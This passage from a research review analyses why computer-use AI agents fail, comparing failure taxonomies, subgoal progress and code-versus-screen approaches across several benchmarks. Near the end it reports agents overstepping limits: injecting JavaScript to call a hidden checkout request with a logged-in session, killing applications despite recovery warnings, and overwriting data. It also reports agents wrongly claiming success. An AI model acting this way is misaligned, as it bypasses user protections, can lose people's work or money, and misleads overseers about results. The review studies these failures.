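| | Keeps replanning without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| | Relies on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution and grounding | Picks the wrong position or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| | Uses wrong arguments or an unavailable action | 6 | 4.9% |
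| | Loses state from earlier steps | 2 | 1.6% |
| Verification | Repeats an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| | Stops too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| | Misses or botches a check | 4 | 3.3% |
| Other | Fits none of the groups | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | Could belong to more than one group | 8 | 6.6% |

Planning and verification account for 91 failures (75%), and execution and grounding for 17 (14%). Misplaced clicks and lost state, the closest matches to perception and memory, account for only 11 runs.

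That 9% is probably too low. Dong and colleagues adapted their categories from a scheme for teams of language-model agents. They added a category for grounding but none for misreading the screen, so when an agent mistakes cell C8 for C7, they have to count the error under another category.

The largest category is also open to dispute. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues classify this as ignoring feedback, but the agent may have failed to notice that the screen hadn't changed (a perception failure) or lost track of its earlier clicks (a memory failure). Moving all 36 runs in this category to perception and memory would bring their total to 47, or 39%, and leave 55 for planning and checking.

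The cause labels are also less certain than the judgments of whether a run had really failed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two models scored 0.41 on the cause and 0.71 on whether the failure was real. Of the 122 genuine failures, 75 come from the older web runs, so the audit is a weak guide to late-2026 agents on long desktop tasks.

### Root causes on OSWorld

Six researchers labeled 184 failed OSWorld runs for *CUADebug*, with more than one person on each run. They traced a third of the failures to perception or grounding:

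| Agent | Perception | Grounding and interaction | Reasoning and control | System faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 11 | 76 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| All | 36 (20%) | 25 (14%) | 110 (60%) | 13 (7%) |

The 60% of failures attributed to reasoning cover 13 subtypes, including losing context, "remembering" something that never happened and misreading the result of an action. Some of these 110 failures presumably belong to memory or perception rather than planning, which would put their combined share above a third. A revision from August 2026 adds a fifth main group, so its counts may differ.

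*CUADebug* also restarted failed Claude runs one step before the root error and gave the agent the human diagnosis and correction. The agent avoided the original error in 72 cases, but in 43 of them it made a new critical one. It completed 20% of the tasks, compared with 14% when it had only the history of its first attempt. With diagnoses written by a model, it completed 28%, but those runs restarted from different points, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model's diagnoses were better.

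In the worked example, an agent that gets past a misreading still fails if it makes a bad decision later. The restarted runs suggest that this is common. An earliest-error label identifies only the first error, and many of these runs had a later error that was also enough to cause failure.

Models are still poor at assigning such labels. The best of three models, using *CUADebug*'s inspection tools, matched the human choice of main group in 61% of the Claude runs. Always answering "reasoning" would have matched about as often. This is a reason to be careful with percentages based only on a model's labels, such as the misreading counts in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*.

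### Progress by subgoal

People agree more easily on where an agent got stuck than on why. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 Linux desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each depending on the ones before it. Annotators marked which subgoal each step in recorded runs was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took over 5,000 hours. Independent annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.85 to 0.99 on the scale where Dong and colleagues' judges scored 0.41.

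GPT-5.6 Sol then applied the same labels to new runs by 14 models. The click, drag and keyboard columns show how often each type of action made progress toward a feasible subgoal.

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard | Steps spent on each failed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 18.9 |
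| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 12.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 64.3 |

A click can land where the agent aimed and still make no progress, because the agent may have chosen the wrong menu. Comparing clicks with keyboard actions in the same model gives better evidence of missed clicks. MiniMax M3 made progress with 78% of its keyboard steps but only 39% of its clicks, and Wang and colleagues show it trying to close a window and missing the "x". For Opus 5, the gap is four percentage points. Misplaced clicks are evidently a serious problem for MiniMax and a small one for Opus.

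Better pointing doesn't guarantee more finished tasks. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of useful drags rose by 33 percentage points and the share of useful clicks by six, but task success rose by only one, well within sampling error. Qwen 3.8 27B clicks almost as productively as GPT-5.6 Sol but finishes fewer than half as many tasks. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so one that Qwen can't work out blocks everything after it.

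Labeling by subgoal also shows wasted effort that a final score doesn't show. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck on several, once for 59 steps, while doing things unrelated to the task. It may have made a bad decision or lost track of the current subgoal. Models also differ in how soon they abandon an impossible subgoal. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each one, Sonnet 5 spent 39.8, and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7.

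The success rates are more reliable than the columns for each kind of action. The GPT-5.6 Sol judge agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, nearly as often as a second person did. It was less accurate than the second person at judging whether a step made progress, scoring 75 compared with 94.

### Misplaced clicks from Agent S to GTA1

Misplaced clicks used to account for a larger share of failures. Agent S, the 2024 predecessor of Agent S2, failed about 49 tasks in a sample of 65 from OSWorld. Its developers labeled every error and found grounding errors in 53% of the failures, planning errors in 35% and "execution" errors in 80%. Execution errors were repeated actions, drift from the current subgoal and similar lapses, which Dong and colleagues would mostly classify as planning or verification errors. The developers had no category for memory. By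 the time of Agent S2, in 2025, planning failures had become the most common kind.

*OSWorld-Human*, a study of agents' speed, traced 23% of GTA1's failures to poor grounding, meaning the plan was right but the coordinates were wrong. It examined only 39 tasks, so the 23% is probably three or four failures. In one of them, the planner's instruction was to click the blue "Open" button in Visual Studio Code, but the grounder kept missing it until the run ended at step 100.

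Calling this a grounding failure is fair, but the planner also kept issuing a click that wasn't working. An agent that detected the repeated misses could have opened the folder with a keyboard shortcut. Dong and colleagues might well have labeled the same run as repeating an action without effect.

### The case for perception and memory

The best evidence that perception and memory are the main causes of failure comes from experiments that improved them, because the results don't depend on how anyone categorizes failures. Adding a competent grounder to o3 more than doubled its success on OSWorld. On MemGUI-Bench, letting M3A keep its whole conversation raised success by 19 points. Neither change should have helped so much if planning had been the main obstacle in those setups.

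Failure labels can support the same view. MemGUI-Bench classed 58.9% of its non-timeout failures as memory errors, and *OSWORLD 2.0* concluded that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), over a thousand people set their own tasks and judged the results. Even the best agents lost track of repetitive jobs such as converting a batch of files or compiling a season's statistics. They also appended text instead of replacing it and clicked on things that weren't clickable. The study gives no percentages for these errors, and it reports that ordinary planning and grounding errors were also common.

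*EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents on websites, and some of its settings include first-person video of the user's surroundings. In its plain computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures occurred because the agent didn't match the user's description or picture to the right item on the site. These failures partly involve perception, but interpreting a description also takes language understanding.

Labels may also understate perception and memory failures because an early error can make later decisions look like planning mistakes. Suppose an agent reads a budget as $1,000 instead of $10,000 and then rejects every reasonable hotel. An annotator who doesn't check the original figure will see a planning failure. Several of the studies that find mostly planning failures also count forgotten facts as planning or reasoning failures.

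### The case for planning and checking

Other experiments, however, suggest that reducing perception errors often does little to raise task success. Once an agent clicks fairly well, better clicking adds little. Using the larger GTA1 grounder raised the OSWorld-Verified score by just over two points, while replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised it by about eight. Adding extra checks to AGMem's crops removed 114 misreadings but led to only four or five more completed tasks. In *CUADebug*, when the agent got past its first error, it usually made another.

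Perception errors were also rare in one study of phone tasks. *ElderBench* (2026) tests phone agents on requests from older adults, which are often vague. Its researchers read all 63 failures of one agent, AutoGLM, on 130 live tasks. In 57.1% of them, the agent misjudged what the user wanted or what it was able to do, and in 33.3% it planned badly or lost track of its progress. Only two failures, or 3.2%, came from visual or action errors. However, the study puts planning and state tracking in one category, so some of the 33.3% are memory failures.

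Checking has a further advantage, because it can catch errors of every kind. In the worked example, suppose a check catches and repairs half of each kind of error. The ruin rates fall to 20%, 15% and 25%, and success rises from 21% to 51%:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.51

Perfecting any single component achieves at most 42%, so checking could be the best component to improve even if most failures begin with a misreading.

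However, the example assumes that the check works, and checking depends on perception and memory. When an agent overlooks an error banner, one side calls it a failure to check and the other a failure to see, so part of the dispute is about how to classify the same error.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Failures | Reading and grounding | Memory | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
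| Dong and colleagues | 122, web and desktop | 7%, grounding only | 2% | 75% |
| *CUADebug* | 184, desktop | 33% | Counted as reasoning | 60% |
| *ElderBench* | 63, phone | 3% | Counted with planning | 90%, including misjudged requests |
| MemGUI-Bench | 343, phone, mostly memory tasks | No category | 59% | No category |

Agent strength explains some of the spread. Grounding could plausibly be a bottleneck for MiniMax M3 but is unlikely to be one for Opus 5. *EgoUseBench* compares four agents on the same test and finds that their most common errors differ. In the settings with first-person video, Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B most often failed to match a description to an item. Terra and DeepSeek more often pursued the wrong target, for instance because they continued with the original request after the user had changed it.

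Task length matters mostly for memory. An OSWorld task takes about 30 steps, often in one program. Much of what the agent needs stays on the screen, so it isn't surprising that Dong and colleagues found lost state in two of 122 failures. The tasks in MemGUI-Bench were chosen to require the agent to carry facts between screens. Both results can be right, but neither shows what share of failures memory would cause in a 300-step office job.

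The interface determines which errors are possible. Agent S picked numbered elements from an accessibility tree, so it could choose the wrong element but couldn't click slightly outside the right one, as a coordinate-based agent can. Vague requests, like those in *ElderBench*, add misunderstandings that precise instructions would prevent. The most common type of failure can also differ between benchmarks, even within one study, as *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* found.

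Much of the remaining difference between studies comes from how they label failures. *CUADebug* and Dong and colleagues both look for the earliest decisive error and include OSWorld runs. Yet misreadings make up 20% of failures in one study, while the other has no label for them.

### Tasks that fail only sometimes

All these studies label individual runs, but the same agent can fail a task in one run and complete it in the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so it completed about 42% in only some of the runs and about 22% in none.

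In a separate set of three runs, the same agent succeeded 57.6% of the time. Combining the figures suggests that about half of its failed runs were on tasks it could sometimes complete. When it succeeded at those tasks, it must have read the screens and kept track of the facts well enough, so its failures on them are lapses, which can occur in reading, memory or choice of method.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried several ways to make agents more consistent:

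| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 56.1% | 67.5% | 51.6% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined over two rounds of earlier runs | 72.5% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

Clearer instructions removed a quarter of GPT-5's failures without any change to its vision or memory. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had access to the scoring script when they wrote the instructions, so some of the gain probably comes from telling the agent which of several reasonable results the script would accept. Dong and colleagues would call some of those failures scoring errors.

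Changing the desktop's appearance had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's score by 1.5 points and Claude's by 2.7, while Kimi's rose slightly. An agent whose success depended on fragile screen reading should have lost more points, though this test can't detect misreadings that occur on every version of a screen. Refined plans raised GPT-5's score by another four points but didn't improve Claude's.

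The models remained unreliable even when the randomness was removed from their outputs. Removing it raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. When an agent fails a task in different ways on different runs, two annotators who read different runs can name different causes and both be right.

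## Working around the screen with code and text

Agents can do many tasks through text or code instead of clicking, which avoids errors from misreading the screen. Comparing the two approaches gives another estimate of how much perception and memory limit agents.

The accessibility tree is the alternative closest to a screenshot. It lists each element's type and position and, if the developer supplied one, its name. On the web, an agent can also read the nested elements that the browser uses to draw the page. An agent can skip the graphical interface by typing commands that run programs directly, or by writing a script that combines many commands. Some software also accepts direct requests through an API, such as "create this calendar event".

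Text can supply facts that an image lacks. *Tactile* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot that contains the word "Send". The screenshot usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke.

### Filling a column by clicking and by script

In one OSWorld task, the agent must fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. For example, a column of 30 rows might have "North" in B1, three blanks below it, "South" in B5, and so on.

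| | By clicking | By script |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | See which cells are blank | Find the file, the sheet and the column |
| For each blank | Remember the value above, select the right cell, and notice if the selection is off by one | Nothing, since a variable in the program holds the last value |
| Afterward | Look over the column and save | Read the column back from the file |
| Typical mistake | One cell skipped or filled wrongly | The same mistake in every row |

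The script replaces dozens of small acts of reading and remembering with a few lines of code. The agent still needs some information from the screen, because the user may have said only "this spreadsheet" without naming the open file. The script also introduces a new kind of hidden state, because the spreadsheet program keeps its own copy of the file in memory, possibly with unsaved edits that are missing from the version the script reads. If someone later presses Save in that window, the old copy can overwrite the script's work. A simple script also treats a cell that contains a single space as filled, although the cell looks blank on the screen.

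### Gaps in accessibility trees

Accessibility trees help agents that click inaccurately. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), an agent completed 15.6% of tasks with a plain tree and 7.0% with screenshots. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) also found that trees generally beat screenshots on healthcare paperwork, but it notes that trees are often unavailable in real deployments. The low scores in *A11y-Compressor* suggest that its model is weak by current standards, and a model that already clicks accurately would presumably gain less from a tree.

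In a flight-booking task from *A11y-Compressor*, a privacy dialog covered the page. The agent using screenshots recognized the dialog but kept missing its buttons until it ran out of steps. The agent using the accessibility tree didn't realize that the dialog was blocking the page and tried to use the page anyway.

Many trees are also incomplete, because developers often leave out the names that screen readers rely on. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 49,822 screens from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of phone tasks used to train agents. Of the elements that needed a description because they showed no text, 57% had one. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, since some of the unnamed images are only decoration. Among inputs such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, only 27% had a name, or 31% if hint text counts as one.

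Benchmarks built from recorded tasks may understate these gaps. Among tappable icons without text, the ones people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions nine percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. An unnamed icon does less harm if the agent also has a screenshot, because the tree still gives the icon's exact position and the model can identify it from the picture.

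*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because trees vary by platform and can be missing. *Tactile* uses both trees and screenshots. It starts with the tree, then uses text recognized in the image, and falls back on general visual reasoning only when those fail.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

Comparisons of screen agents and command-line agents usually can't separate the effect of the interface from differences in the tasks. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting states and checks on the result. The tasks cover 18 applications in 12 categories of work, from spreadsheets to audio editing. Each instruction describes the desired outcome but not the steps.

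The screen agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents had to use "skills", ready-made commands for each application, such as one that adds a labeled shape to a diagram. They could inspect files but not edit them with their own scripts. A task counted as a success only if it passed every check.

| Model | Success by screen | Success by command | Seconds per task (screen / command) |
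|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 / 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 / 249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 / 209 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.6% | – | 1,421 / – |
| EvoCUA-32B | 23.9% | – | 254 / – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.3% | – | 1,307 / – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% | – / 188 |
| GPT-5.5 with repaired skills | – | 69.3% | – / 163 |

All three models that worked both ways did at least about twice as well using the screen as using skills, though they took longer on screen. The skills did worse mainly because they couldn't do much of what the tasks required. Zhou and colleagues found that the original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After they had GPT-5.5 repair the skills to cover every check, its success rate rose by 21 points to 69.3%, higher than any screen agent's. The repairs drew on the benchmark's own checking code, so this figure estimates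 what complete skills would allow. Skills written for unfamiliar tasks would probably do worse.

Whether the command line or the screen worked better also depended on the task. With the original skills, GPT-5.5 completed every game-development task from the command line, while GPT-5.4 completed 84% by screen. On web tasks, the screen agent completed 88% and the command-line agent 35%. One task called for a four-page diagram, which the command-line agents built directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps partway through.

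Contrary to the usual expectation, GPT-5.4 completed more spreadsheet tasks by screen (61.1%) than GPT-5.5 did with the original skills (47.2%) or the repaired ones (41.7%). The percentages imply 36 spreadsheet tasks, so the drop after repair is only two tasks. These results are weak evidence about the column-filling script above, because the rules forbade such scripts.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that command-line agents are limited by the range of their skills, while screen agents have difficulty with reliable, grounded interaction over long workflows. The repair experiment supports the claim about command-line agents well, although 31% of tasks still failed once the skills were complete. In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, 94% involved missing or faulty skills. Other runs failed on values that an application normally fills in by default. For example, an agent asked to add a sphere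 labeled "Planet" to a FreeCAD drawing also changed the object's internal name, which the application would have left as "Sphere".

The evidence for the second part is less direct. Of 80 failed screen runs, Zhou and colleagues attributed 61% to errors in carrying out the workflow, such as doing steps in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation, and 39% to trouble finding the right menu or control. Neither category separates misreading from forgetting or poor planning. In some of these runs, the agent also failed to check the result. In one, it correctly put three labels on an audio track, went through an export dialog and stopped without noticing that no file had been exported.

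A further experiment does help separate the causes. On 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the procedure as well as the goal, including menu paths and the order of actions. Success rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task, while the average time fell by a fifth. The written procedure comes close to giving the model perfect knowledge of the steps, so it should have fixed many of the workflow failures if most of them came from not knowing what to do. The remaining failures must mostly come from executing the steps, keeping track of them or checking the result. This fits the claim that perception and memory matter, but it doesn't rule out poor checking as a cause.

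### Phones without a screen

Android also has a command line, through which an agent can read databases and change settings. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents use it without seeing the screen. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 69.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best screen agent they ran themselves. On the longer tasks of MobileWorld, the figures were 51.9% and 43.2%.

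Gu and colleagues found a working sequence of commands for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, so an agent could in principle complete those tasks from the command line. The other 13 required things like transcribing a photographed receipt or drawing freehand.

Gu and colleagues also wrote 45 types of task that suit the command line. Some require combining information from several apps, such as checking whether anyone texted the user during yesterday's meetings. No screen agent completed more than 11% of these tasks, while the three command-line agents completed 26% to 48%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the screen agents couldn't maintain state across apps when they saw one screenshot at a time. A database query can compare meeting times with message times directly, so the agent has less to remember. But the screen agents used open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker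 than Opus 4.7, so some of the gap is probably due to the models.

### What a high OSWorld score can hide

Epoch AI estimates that code can complete all or much of about 45% of OSWorld tasks. One author categorized every task by hand, and another reviewed a random sample. Some tasks explicitly require a terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. For others, such as installing a Visual Studio Code extension from a file, a command is easier.

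Agents use code to work around the screen even when their harness has no special tool for running it. In an OSWorld task that involved collecting contact details in a spreadsheet, Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages, which the benchmark doesn't penalize.

Suppose an agent completes all of that 45% through code, with little need to read the screen closely. It could score 78% overall while failing 40% of the remaining tasks. A score of 90% is better evidence of good perception, because the agent would have to complete at least 82% of the remaining tasks.

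Some of those remaining tasks may not need the screen either. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) ran two coding agents on OSWorld-Verified without a special method for controlling the interface. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 54.0% with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code scored 49.9% with Opus 4.7. After an audit, these figures rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models scored about 78% as screen agents, so code alone could do much of what the benchmark measures as computer use.

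### Code and clicks in OSWorld 2.0

Agents on the longer successor test also differ in how much they rely on code. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, API or file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted 37% to such operations and 37% to the visible interface. The appendix sorts the runs by main method and gives lower figures for code, but the contrast between the two models is similar. It also labels the problems in each run, and a run can have several.

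| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method: code, API or files | 71% | 14% |
| Main method: visible interface | 5% | 27% |
| Main method: a mixture | 20% | 47% |
| Trouble reading or locating things on screen | 20% | 46% |
| Final result not exactly right | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped too early or wrongly reported success | 83% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 had trouble with the screen in less than half as many runs as Opus 4.7, yet the two had nearly the same overall scores and stopped too early about equally often. If misreading the screen had been the main obstacle, GPT-5.5, which mostly avoided it, should have scored higher. This is evidence that checking matters, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in other abilities and writing code introduces its own errors. GPT-5.5 also labeled the runs, including its own, though people verified the labels.

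Direct editing can damage content that the application would have protected, such as the row that GPT-5.5 overwrote in the purchase-order spreadsheet. In a presentation task, the same model had to build an animated transition from editable objects, but it produced a series of rendered images. The slides may have looked right, but the user couldn't have edited the animation.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that the two agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, 27 out of 108 for GPT-5.5 and 45 out of 108 for Opus 4.7. This category also includes killing applications and changing system settings, and system changes occurred in 35 of Opus 4.7's runs. Calling hidden APIs, changing an application's internal state and reusing login sessions occurred in at most 28 of the 216 runs, or 13%.

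The hotel task with the drifting pop-up is one of those 28. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and unresponsive buttons, GPT-5.5 injected JavaScript to search the site's code and found the internal request that opens the checkout page. It sent that request with the browser's logged-in session, selected the Deluxe Suite and received full marks. On a real site, a request like this could skip a price warning or a confirmation meant for the customer. In another run, an agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its document-recovery warnings, which could lose a user's unsaved work.

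### Is avoiding the screen a strength or a symptom?

There is a strong case for using code when the work has a clear structure. A script can change 10,000 rows as easily as 30, doesn't risk clicking a few pixels off target, and can store intermediate results in a file instead of the agent's context. Code is least suited to visual work, software with no usable commands, and tasks where the interface enforces rules that a direct edit would skip.

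Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents write code because they can't operate interfaces as people do, and that this inability may be the real bottleneck. The hotel run fits this explanation, since reverse-engineering a booking site is harder than clicking a button. Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in the argument because it is developing a vision-first agent with a separate component for fast mouse and keyboard control.

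Its claim that agents bypassed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks is also too strong. Code was the main method in 71% of GPT-5.5's runs, but in only 29% of runs across the four models whose runs the benchmark's developers labeled. An agent may also choose a script because it is the better tool, as a person who knows Python might when filling a long column. When Zhou and colleagues banned scripts, GPT-5.4 still completed 59% of its tasks by clicking and typing.
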